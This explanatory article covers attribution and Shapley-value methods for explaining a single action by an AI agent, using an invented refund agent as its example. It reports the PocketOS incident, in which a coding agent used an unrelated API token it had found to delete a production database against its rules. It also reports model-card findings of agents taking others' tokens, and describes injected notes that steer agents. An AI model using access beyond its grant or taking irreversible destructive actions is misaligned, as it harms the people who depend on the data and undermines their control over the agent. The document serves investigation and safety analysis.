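# Explaining a single consequential action by an AI agent after the fact

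## What does it mean to explain one action by an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a user's message or the output of a program, and chooses an action, such as a call to an outside tool. Businesses now let agents write software, answer customers and operate live computer systems, so a single step can erase data or pay out money. When that happens, people ask why the agent did it. Researchers who work on explaining single actions try to answer from whatever records of the run exist.

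### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It then searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command, volumeDelete, to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. In nine seconds, the command erased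 the storage volume that held the live database, along with the backups in the same volume.

Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reported an outage of more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the lost data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken, though a model's account of itself needs checking like any other evidence.

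"Why did it do that?" can mean at least four things here, and people who argue about the incident are often answering different ones.

The credential error is an obvious candidate for what in the agent's context led it to act, and so is the token, without which the agent had no obvious way to carry out the deletion. The context also included instructions that weighed against acting. The agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them, and Crane confirmed that the quotation fits Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so deleting a cloud volume is not strictly a git command, and whether that gap mattered would need testing. Crane's post reproduces the command and the confession but not the steps in between, so an outsider can list the candidates but cannot tell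 how much each one mattered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement by then.

A preventive change may alter the agent's decision or only the result of that decision. If the token had not been in that file, the agent might have asked Crane for help, or it might have kept looking. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, the agent could well have sent the same command, and Railway would have refused it. Both changes count as prevention, but evidence that the narrower token would have worked is not evidence about the agent's decision.

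Explaining why the act did harm is different from explaining why the agent sent the command. There is a good deal of evidence about the harm, and some disagreement. Crane blamed Railway for tokens with blanket authority, for an interface that asked for no confirmation, and for backups stored beside the data they were meant to protect. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens did exist, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but conceded that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Abdelwahab also explained that deletions in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the older programming interface that the agent called deleted data immediately. Abdelwahab said that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway kept further copies off-site. The recovery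 of the data supports that last claim. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that part of the delay occurred because a Railway support engineer believed someone was already working on the ticket.

Explaining an action can mean identifying what in training made it likely. Some of the evidence predates the incident. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) described the model taking access tokens without asking during internal use. In one case, the model lacked the GitHub login it needed, so it used another user's token that it had found. Anthropic also ran an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts, and "over-eager" behaviour was among the most common concerns. This is good evidence that the habit existed before release, but it does not trace the habit to particular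 data or rewards, as a full explanation would need to.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) instead sorts the causes of an incident into system factors (design and development choices), contextual factors (such as the tools available to the agent) and cognitive errors (failures to understand information or to decide well). If an agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and the developer's failure to filter incoming text is a system factor. The paper acknowledges that the line between the two can blur. Asking four questions avoids some of this problem because one fact can help answer several of them, as the PocketOS token does for three.

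An action is consequential when it changes something that people depend on and cannot easily restore. Most steps in a run, such as reading a file, running a test, or drafting and revising a reply, are not consequential. The volumeDelete command was consequential partly because it bypassed the 48-hour wait that the same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have started. A consequential action also doesn't have to produce an error message. Railway's system accepted the command as valid and carried it out.

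### Policy, history and target action

An agent's policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. In current agents, this rule is usually a neural network. A run is one execution of the agent from start to finish (called an episode in reinforcement learning), and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and actions. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a trajectory into components, each a single observation or action, such as a user message, a retrieved memory, a tool result or a stretch of reasoning. The target action is the one that somebody wants to explain.

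If the target action a came at step t, the history before it is

h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

where each o is an observation, each earlier a is an action, and o₀ holds the instructions and the request that started the run. The agent draws the target action from its policy, given that history:

a ~ π(· | h)

A language model writes an action in tokens, which are short pieces of text. The probability of one exact command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on h and the tokens already written. A looser description of an action, such as "issue a refund", covers many possible wordings, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

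The four questions relate to this expression in different ways. To find what in the context led to the action, we hold π fixed and examine which parts of h mattered. The training question is about how π was produced. The harm question is about what happened after the agent took action a, in systems outside the formula. Preventive measures can target any of these.

The tilde in the formula means "drawn from", and it puts a limit on what an explanation can deliver. With the same policy and the same history, the agent might have done something else. The history can explain why the action had the probability it had. Why the draw then fell on this action and not on another is a matter of random numbers, and there may be nothing more to learn about it. (If the operator has turned the randomness off, so that the model always writes its most probable token, this difficulty mostly goes away.)

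It also helps to say what the alternative was. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) frames the question as "why this action now", relative to the other actions open to the agent in its current state. At PocketOS, "why did the agent delete a volume instead of asking Crane?" may well have a different answer from "why did the agent delete the production volume instead of some other one?"

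The methods discussed here are post hoc, meaning they explain behaviour after it has happened and without altering the system. An alternative is to use a model simple enough for people to read directly, such as a small decision tree. One large family of post hoc methods, called attribution methods, scores each input or component by its contribution to the target action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines the task for agents as ranking the earlier components of a trajectory by their contribution to an observed behaviour. The right answer can be one primary cause or a chain of several steps.

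### What usually happens and what happened this time

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case, and philosophers and computer scientists have built formal theories of actual causes. The actual cause may not be a common cause of that kind of outcome. Wet roads cause skids, which is useful for a highway engineer to know, but a car that left a wet road last night may have done so because a tyre burst. Wasps hardly ever cause crashes, yet a wasp in the car may have caused this one.

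An aggregate explanation describes what tends to influence an agent over many runs, while a single-event explanation describes what produced one action in one run.

Anthropic's findings about Opus 4.6 describe how the model tends to behave. Besides reporting that it took tokens, Anthropic tested the model on more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios and had an earlier model, Opus 4.5, grade the transcripts. In scenarios with risky commands, such as "nuking data volumes", Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5. Two months after Anthropic released those results, Opus 4.6 deleted a data volume. The deletion doesn't contradict the results, because an average over a hundred scenarios allows for exceptions, but the average can't show what caused this one. The known habit of taking tokens makes it more reasonable to guess that the same habit was at work on 24 April, but this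 remains a guess until someone examines that run.

Researchers noticed the gap before such agents were common. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a September 2024 seminar, Baier, Keane and colleagues observed that many methods either explain isolated actions, and so miss how behaviour unfolds over time, or summarise an entire policy, often at too high a level to be useful.

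### A refund agent

An invented case is easier to work through than PocketOS, because no one outside the companies involved can compute the probabilities in that case. Qian and colleagues describe a customer service agent whose user asks about a delayed shipment. The agent issues a refund that nobody requested, influenced by a stored memory in which refunds earned high ratings. No error occurs and the customer may be delighted, so methods that search for the failed step in a failed run find nothing. But the company has paid out money for no good reason and may keep doing so.

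Suppose the refund agent has three inputs that might matter, on top of its standing instructions:

- U, the user's message asking about a late parcel
- M, a memory entry showing that customers rated past refunds highly
- P, a policy note that restricts refunds (an addition to the original case)

All three were present in the run to be explained, and the agent issued a refund. Suppose also that someone can run the agent with any of the three left out and measure how often it issues a refund. The numbers below are invented.

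| Inputs present | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| U | 0.05 |
| M | 0.30 |
| P | 0.01 |
| U and M | 0.80 |
| U and P | 0.03 |
| M and P | 0.10 |
| U, M and P | 0.40 |

The effect of each input depends on which others are present. On its own, the user's message raises the probability of a refund from 0.02 to 0.05. When the memory is also present, the message raises it from 0.30 to 0.80. Adding the policy note then lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.40, so the note made the refund less likely even though it did not prevent it this time.

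The last row describes the actual run. Given its inputs, the agent was more likely not to issue the refund. A thousand runs with the same inputs would produce about 400 refunds, and the action to explain is one of those.

Suppose somebody explains the refund by saying that the parcel was late and the customer deserved compensation. That explanation omits the memory entry, and with only the message and the policy note, the probability of a refund is 0.03, so it leaves out most of what made the refund likely. In the standard terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce convincing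 ones, but nothing in that training makes them reflect how the model actually works. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that large language models also tend to favor plausibility over faithfulness when they explain themselves, because of how developers train them.

Testing for faithfulness usually means changing something and watching what the agent does. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Resampling tests such a claim by restarting the agent many times from a point in the recorded run, with and without the change, and counting the results. This method suits questions about the agent's choice but is of little use for finding out where Railway kept its backups.

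| Question | Kind of method |
|---|---|
| What in the context led the agent to act? | Attribution over inputs and earlier steps; measurements inside the model |
| What change would have stopped it? | Counterfactuals, with resampling to test changes to what the agent saw |
| Why did the act do harm? | Investigation of permissions, safeguards and backups; analysis of actual causes |
| What in training made it likely? | Tests over many runs, comparison between models, review of training records |

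## Which parts of the agent's input mattered to the decision?

An analyst can score the parts of an agent's input by changing or removing some of them and measuring how the probability of the target action changes. For the refund agent, the parts are the message U, the memory M and the policy note P, and the probability to explain is 0.40. Several methods do this, and they can give different answers about which part mattered most, even from the same measurements.

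### Gradients, occlusion and local surrogates

Gradient saliency needs the least computing. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the probability of an action varies smoothly with those numbers. One extra pass through the network gives the slope of the probability with respect to every number. To score the memory entry, the analyst adds up the sizes of the slopes over its tokens. A high score means a tiny change in those embeddings would noticeably move the probability of a refund.

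Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, though, and a slope can be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. If the memory entry has pushed the probability of a refund almost to 1, the curve is nearly flat there, so the entry gets a score near zero even if deleting it would prevent the refund. The method also requires the model's weights, so Crane could not have used it on Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not release.

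Occlusion avoids both problems by removing a part outright and measuring what happens. Removing one part at a time is leave-one-out scoring:

score of i = π(a | h) − π(a | h without i)

For the refund agent, this gives 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for U, 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37 for M and 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40 for P. On this measure, the policy note had the largest effect of the three and made the refund less likely.

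Leave-one-out gives too little credit to parts that can substitute for each other. If the agent's memory held two entries about well-rated refunds, and either was enough to trigger a refund, removing one would change nothing, so both would score zero. The method gives too much credit when an action needs two parts together. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives an example with two inputs where the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, so each scores 1 and the scores total 2, although the total effect is only 1.

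A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the agent on inputs similar to a given one. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, records the agent's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each coefficient of the linear model is the score for one part of the input.

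The answer can depend on how much more weight the near copies get. If all eight rows of the refund table count equally, the best-fitting coefficients are 0.21 for U, 0.37 for M and −0.16 for P, so the memory ranks well above the other two. If only the actual run and the three inputs with one part missing count, the coefficients become the leave-one-out scores, and the policy note ranks above the memory. The linear model can also fit badly. With equal weights, it predicts a refund probability of 0.59 for the message and memory together, but the true figure is 0.80. The model adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent how these two reinforce each other.

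Researchers first tried such methods on agents that play games. In 2018 Greydanus and colleagues blurred small patches of the screen in Atari games and measured how much the agent's policy changed. This produced heat maps, or saliency maps, of the areas the agent relied on. In 2020 Puri and colleagues used a similar method for chess and other games, but gave more weight to changes that specifically affected the chosen move. The same year Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested the causal claims that people make from saliency maps by altering the games directly and checking whether the agents responded as people would expect from the maps. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it, because any hypothesis drawn from a map still has to be tested.

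### Shapley values

The three leave-one-out scores for the refund agent add up to 0.27, but the probability of a refund is 0.38 higher with all three parts of the input than with none, so the scores do not divide the effect among the parts. Shapley values do divide it, using a method Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to share a payoff among players who earned it jointly. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament of 100 seats, where parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2. No party has a majority but any two do, so all three parties have the same Shapley value, one third.

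In attribution, the players are the parts of the input, and the payoff v(S) is the probability of the target action when only the parts in the set S are present. If N is the set of all n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what part i adds to the parts in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. A simpler way to get the same number is to add the parts one at a time in every possible order, write down what each adds when it arrives, and take the average. The refund agent has six orders:

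| Order of arrival | U adds | M adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, M, P | 0.03 | 0.75 | −0.40 |
| U, P, M | 0.03 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| M, U, P | 0.50 | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| M, P, U | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| P, U, M | 0.02 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| P, M, U | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.357 | −0.173 |

Each figure above the averages is the difference between two probabilities in the refund table. The averages sum to 0.38, as they should (the rounded figures give 0.381). The memory contributed almost twice as much as the message, and the note had the opposite effect.

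Shapley proved that only one scoring rule satisfies all of the following axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the probability with every part present and the probability with none.
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same score.
- Nullity: a part that never changes the probability, whatever else is present, scores zero.
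- Linearity: if an operator sends some fraction of requests to one policy and the rest to another, a part's score for the mixture is the average of its scores for the two policies, weighted by those fractions.

These conditions make sense for dividing money, but it is less clear that an explanation of one action should meet them. The user's message adds 0.03 on its own and 0.50 alongside the memory, and its score of 0.197 matches neither. The actual run also has surprisingly little weight in the score. The formula gives a weight of 1/n to the comparison between the full input and the input without part i, which is a third for the refund agent and only a twentieth for an agent with 20 parts in its context. The rest of the score comes from inputs that are missing at least one other part, and none of those occurred.

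Shapley values can hide what an investigator wants to know. Suppose a second refund agent matches the first in six of the eight rows, but its refund probability is 0.67 instead of 0.30 with the memory alone, and 0.40 instead of 0.03 with the message and the policy note. Its Shapley values are identical to the first agent's: 0.197, 0.357 and −0.173. But deleting the memory from the first agent's input would have cut the probability of a refund from 0.40 to 0.03, while deleting it from the second agent's would have made no difference. Anyone who publishes the Shapley values for a single action should therefore also publish the underlying probabilities, or at least the leave-one-out scores.

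### What it means for an input to be absent

Every method that removes inputs needs a rule for what the agent gets in their place. The refund table uses deletion, which is easy with text but can leave an input the agent would rarely see at work, such as a customer service request with no customer message. A fixed baseline, such as a line reading "no relevant memories", keeps the format intact, but it also gives the agent new information that it may respond to.

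The analyst can also replace a part of the input with a draw from other data. Suppose half the entries in the refund agent's memory store show well-rated refunds and the other half are unrelated to refunds. Replacing M with a random entry would then give an average refund probability of (0.40 + 0.03)/2 = 0.215, and M's leave-one-out score would fall from 0.37 to about 0.19. Both scores are correct, but the first compares M with no entry and the second with a typical entry.

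Beechey and colleagues show how much this can matter with an example of a self-driving car at a junction. The road sign has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. One version of the car follows the arrow if it is visible and otherwise picks a direction at random. For this car, the arrow scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0. Another version can work out the turn from either the arrow or the distance, so each scores 0.25. The two cars behave identically when the whole sign is visible, so nobody could tell them apart from records of their normal driving.

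Their own method fills in missing inputs using only situations the agent actually visits. In the example, the car passes only two signs, one with a right arrow and 10 miles, the other with a left arrow and 2 miles. When only the 10-mile distance is given, the method looks at the visited situations with that distance, and the car turns right in all of them. The arrow and the distance therefore score 0.25 each. They would get the same scores even if the car never used the distance, because the calculation uses only what the car does at signs it has seen.

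Drawing each missing value without regard to the known ones avoids this, because an input that the policy ignores always scores zero. However, it can create signs that do not exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles, and it is hard to interpret what a policy does in an impossible situation. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach, partly because neural networks tend to use all of their inputs at least a little. Their choice seems right for measuring how much information an input carried. But it can give half the credit to a number the agent never used, which is a serious flaw when the aim is to find out what the agent responded to on one occasion. Deletion or independent draws are safer for that purpose.

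Whichever rule the analyst picks, each added part doubles the number of combinations, from 8 for three parts to 1,024 for 10 and 1,048,576 for 20. If the agent's actions vary randomly between runs, the analyst must run each combination several times. Even with 100 runs, a measured probability of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.05. Testing 20 parts with 100 runs per combination would take more than 100 million runs.

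Analysts therefore estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee, who released the widely used software package SHAP in 2017, showed that a weighted regression of the kind LIME performs also gives Shapley values if the weights take a particular form. Analysts can then estimate the values by running that regression on a sample of combinations.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

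A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and its return is the total reward it collects, often with later rewards counting for less. Beechey and colleagues point out that "explaining the agent" can mean explaining any of three quantities. Behaviour is the probability of the chosen action, as in the refund example. The outcome is the return the agent can expect when acting on the information it has. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer. Their framework, SVERL, defines a separate Shapley calculation for each quantity.

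At the car's first junction, left and right lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The arrow affects which way the car turns but not its return, so it gets credit for the behaviour but not for the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected return there is 9 with the arrow visible and 4 with a random turn. For the car that follows only arrows, the arrow accounts for the whole 5-point difference.

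Predictions can differ from both. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero on every board. All nine squares therefore score zero for the prediction, even when the opponent is one move from winning. The two squares holding the opponent's marks score highest for the outcome, because without that information the agent would not know to block and would lose.

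According to Beechey and colleagues, several earlier studies ran SHAP on an agent's value function, which estimates future return. The resulting scores explain that estimate, not the agent's behaviour. For the refund agent, separate calculations are needed to find what led it to issue the refund, what made the refund costly and what made a high customer rating look likely. The memory entry could score high in one and low in another. The players can also be agents instead of inputs. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) scores agents for how their actions change their teammates' policies, which concerns the effects of actions and not their sources.

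Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values show neither the causal mechanism behind a choice nor the agent's internal reasoning, and that people tend to infer such explanations from them. For example, in their 2023 paper on the same method, they accidentally swapped the scores of two features, the x and y coordinates in a taxi game, and wrote an interpretation of the swapped scores. They still describe that discussion as not entirely incorrect.

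Calculating Shapley values exactly is feasible only for small problems. The largest example in the SVERL paper is a game of Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid, with 16 features and about 175,000 states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train neural networks to estimate the values. One network learns the probability of each action when some features are hidden. A second learns to produce Shapley values that fit the first network's output. A final correction spreads any remainder equally over the features so that the scores sum to the required total. Once trained, the second network can score any state in a single step.

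They checked the method against exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Errors in the first network carried over into the second. They also ran versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, where training converged after roughly a million updates and did not take noticeably longer as the game grew. Nobody can compute the exact values at that size, so these runs show that training converges but not that the scores are right, since the second network could be reproducing the first one's errors.

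Training a network makes sense when a developer wants explanations for many states or when the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek reject plain sampling because it has to start again for each new state and each change in the policy. An investigator looking into one action has only one state and one policy, so sampling is probably better.

### Tools, prompts and instructions as players

The axioms assume that v(S) is a fixed number, but language-model agents usually produce random output. Naudot and colleagues showed that this randomness can break efficiency. In the sum of all the Shapley values, each combination of inputs other than the full set and the empty set appears with both plus and minus signs, and these terms cancel. If the analyst measures a combination afresh each time it appears, they no longer cancel exactly. Suppose the refund agent's message and memory together give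 0.80 in one batch of runs and 0.74 in the next. The scores then will not add up to the 0.38 that efficiency requires.

The solution is to measure each combination once, store the result and reuse it. This restores every axiom and requires fewer calls to the model. Naudot and colleagues caution that it may also make the model look less random than it is, since one stored answer represents many possible ones. Averaging several answers before storing the result helps, but requires more computation. They also define a variant that requires less computation, which calculates Shapley values within a window of w neighbouring inputs that slides along the prompt, keeping everything outside the window in place.

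| Method, for n inputs | Number of combinations to run | Efficiency | Symmetry | Nullity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, measured afresh each time | proportional to n × 2ⁿ | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, with stored results | 2ⁿ | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of w inputs | about (n − w + 1) × 2ʷ | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | no | yes | yes |

With 10 inputs and a window of 3, the sliding window needs about 64 combinations instead of 1,024. The "yes" entries for fresh measurements guarantee only that an input scores zero if removing it never changes any measured output. When output is random, removing even a useless input will almost always appear to change something, so this guarantee rarely applies.

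Naudot and colleagues compared the methods by giving GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. They treated each symptom as an input and scored each combination of symptoms by how close in meaning the model's answer was to its answer for the full list. Over lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, stored Shapley values agreed most consistently with freshly measured ones, leave-one-out scores fluctuated, and the sliding window fell in between. The experiment used one model and the reference scores were noisy, so it shows that the methods agree with each other to varying degrees but doesn't establish that any of them is correct.

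*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats an agent's tools as the players in a Shapley value calculation. The method runs the agent with different sets of tools and measures how similar each reply is to its reply with all of them. It always removes each tool separately, then tests a random sample of other combinations. For 8 tools, this takes about 130 runs instead of the 256 needed to test every combination.

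The tests used GPT-4o-mini with tools from API-Bank, a benchmark of working programs that an agent can call. With three tools and nine prompts, the expected tool scored highest every time, and scores from repeated runs had a cosine similarity of 0.945, where 1 means identical proportions. After Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm clock and a music player, the expected tool still scored highest for six of seven prompts, averaging 0.53 compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones. Removing the top-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original reply by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.

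That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores themselves come partly from removing each tool and measuring the same similarity. The prompts were also easy. When a user asks for (5+6)×3, it is obvious without a Shapley value that the calculator matters. Similarity between replies is also a poor measure for consequential actions, since "I have issued the refund" and "I have not issued the refund" are nearly the same sentence. The probability of the action itself would be a better measure. Horovicz lists other limits: the method covers only single prompts and replies, ignores the order of tool calls and does not measure how tools work in combination.

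Treating tools as players creates another difficulty, because an agent cannot issue a refund without a refund tool. If the tool joins U, M and P as a fourth player, and the probability of a refund is zero without it, the Shapley values become 0.213 for the tool, 0.186 for the memory, 0.121 for the message and −0.119 for the note. The tool now has the highest value, although it was also present for every customer who did not get a refund. The API token at PocketOS would get a high score for the same reason. Such a score is useful for deciding what access an agent should have, but it does little to explain why the agent used that access.

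*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley values to skills, which are written step-by-step instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It scores each step by its contribution to the agent's success rate on three test cases, so the scores describe how useful a step tends to be rather than what it did in one run. The team ran every combination of steps for three skills: filling in offer letters (10 steps, 1,024 combinations), repairing factory schedules (9 steps, 512) and turning dialogue scripts into graphs (11 steps, 2,048).

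Leave-one-out gave many steps the same score, but their Shapley values differed. In the scheduling skill, a step about when the agent should consider moving a job to another machine scored 0.116. In the offer-letter skill, a sentence about why Word sometimes splits up placeholder text scored −0.019. Liu and colleagues found that valuable steps usually linked a condition to an action, while low-scoring steps often gave correct background that changed no decision.

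When they removed steps from the top of each ranking, average success fell fastest for the Shapley ranking. This comparison somewhat favours Shapley values because, like the Shapley formula, it averages over many combinations of the remaining steps. They also developed a sampling method that picks each new combination based on where the estimates are still uncertain and how many earlier results that combination can be compared with. With budgets of 243 to 363 combinations, its estimates were closer to the exact values than those of the other sampling methods they tried. Each combination requires running the agent on three tasks, so even the smallest budget takes more than 700 runs for one set of instructions.

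### Explanations that fit too many models

The two refund agents with identical Shapley values are an example of a more general problem. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies how much an explanation of one decision reveals about the model that made it. The paper represents what the recipient already knows as a set of possible models. Seeing the decision eliminates every model that would have decided differently, and seeing the explanation may eliminate more. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is strictly less complex than the set left by the decision alone. The paper measures complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well some model in the set can fit randomly assigned labels.

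Whether an explanation is informative depends on how erratically the model could behave, given what the recipient already knows about it. If the recipient knows only that the model is a smooth function, its gradient at one input is not informative, because smooth functions with the same gradient there can behave almost arbitrarily everywhere else. If the recipient also knows that the model's gradients are limited in size and cannot change abruptly, the gradient is informative because it restricts how the model can behave at nearby inputs.

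Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth either, even though SHAP takes in more of the model's behaviour. The scores at an input depend on the tree's overall average and on its output at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can match those values and still fit any finite set of other points. SHAP is informative if the depth has a known limit and there are enough points.

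Additional information can also make an explanation informative. For example, a gradient is informative if it comes with a guarantee that gradients change only slowly around the input, as long as the slopes are bounded. For the refund agent, a comparable guarantee might be that the scores stay about the same when the customer words the complaint differently or the parcel is a day later, which a company could test.

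Günther and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot deduce anything tangible from current explanations of this kind unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. They find it hard to imagine that such methods, in their present form, are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act. This result holds even when the developer cooperates and computes every score exactly.

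Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation of a single decision can fairly be judged by what it reveals about the rest of the model. To the objection that it only has to explain that decision, they reply that nobody can judge the quality of an explanation method if each explanation is considered in isolation. They add that the methods themselves work by probing the model at other inputs. SHAP scores for one decision, for example, are computed from the model's output on other inputs.

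The reply is convincing for a regulator deciding whether to accept a method, but less so for someone who wants to understand one refund. One of the paper's own results illustrates this. In a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, SHAP recovers how far each feature's contribution to the decision differs from its average. By most standards this explains the decision well, yet it counts as uninformative if the separate contributions can be arbitrarily complex. The theorems also concern models with numerical inputs, not text that an analyst switches on and off. An investigator who can rerun the refund agent has eight measured probabilities that bear directly on the case, while a customer or auditor who gets only three scores from the company is in the position that Günther and colleagues describe.

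### What the action was for

Even perfect scores for the current input leave out the action's purpose, which people usually want explained. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that feature attribution may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. At PocketOS, attribution might show that the credential error strongly raised the probability of the deletion, but not whether the agent deleted the volume to clear that error.

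Baier and colleagues point to older automated planning methods that do address purpose. A causal link, for example, records that one action in a plan creates a condition required for a later action. Other planning methods compare the plan with an alternative the user had in mind.

Beechey and colleagues offer a partial answer with their outcome scores, which measure how an input affects the return the agent goes on to collect. These scores take the action's consequences into account, but an effect on the return is not the same as a purpose. Beechey and colleagues also note that many methods that look beyond the single action need a model of the environment or the reward, while SVERL's explanations of behaviour need only the policy and the states it visits. Language-model agents seldom have a formal plan that sets out causal links, and a customer service agent may have no well-defined reward.

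Attribution can reveal more about an agent's purpose if the analyst chooses the parts of the input with a possible purpose in mind. The memory entry in the refund case contains both a past refund and the high rating that followed it. A high score for the whole entry is equally consistent with an agent that is trying to earn good ratings and one that copies whatever it finds in memory. Splitting the entry in two, or changing the rating from high to low while leaving the refund in place, would help distinguish these explanations. If the probability of a refund stays at 0.40 when the old refund has a low rating, the agent was probably not trying to earn a good rating.

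## Why do many attribution methods describe typical behaviour and not one event?

Analysts often compute attribution scores from many different runs, and the scores may then describe how the agent usually behaves while saying little about the action under review. Other runs can enter the calculation in four ways:

- The analyst scores each run separately and publishes the average.
- The analyst fills in a missing input with values from other cases.
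- The analyst trains a network to produce the scores, and it learns mainly from common situations.
- The analyst fits a second, simpler model to the records of many runs and explains that model in place of the agent.

Repeating one run many times does not belong on this list, because every repeat starts from the same inputs as the run to be explained. The refund agent's probability of 0.40 comes from such repeats. The difficulty arises when the runs start from different inputs.

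### Averages over runs

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 runs of a refund agent (the numbers are again invented). The agent issues a refund with probability 0.05 when it has no particular reason to. In 990 runs, the customer has had an account for years, which adds 0.20 to that probability. In the other 10, the account is new and adds nothing, but the customer's message contains an injected note (text planted to give the agent instructions), which adds 0.90.

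Average score for account age = (990 × 0.20 + 10 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.198

Average score for the note = (990 × 0 + 10 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 0.009

Account age scores 22 times as high as the note. But the refund under review came from one of the 10 runs in which the note, not account age, explains the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.95.

The averages still correctly describe what drives refunds across many runs. The agent would issue about 257 refunds over the 1,000 runs, and only nine or ten would involve a note, so a manager who wants to know where the money goes should look at account age. Someone who knew only that a refund had occurred would also be right to guess that account age was the cause, until they read the customer's message.

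Averaging over only the 10 runs would give the note its full score of 0.90, but an analyst would already have to suspect the note to pick out those runs. An analyst could more easily publish each input's highest score in any run, or a plot with one point per run, and either would make the note's high score visible.

Shapley values can describe average behaviour even when the analyst did not choose to average. Beechey and colleagues explain that, because of the linearity axiom, a feature's Shapley value for a model's average error over a dataset equals the average of its Shapley values for the individual cases. The same holds for an agent's success rate on a benchmark. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), for example, presents scores for an agent's modules, such as planning, reasoning and reflection. The method swaps the default modules for test variants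 in every combination and measures the effect on benchmark performance, using a dataset of more than 1,500 entries. Liu and colleagues' scores for the steps of a skill are also averages. Both sets of scores help a developer decide what to improve. Horovicz stays closer to a single event by computing tool scores for one prompt at a time.

### Other cases as the reference point

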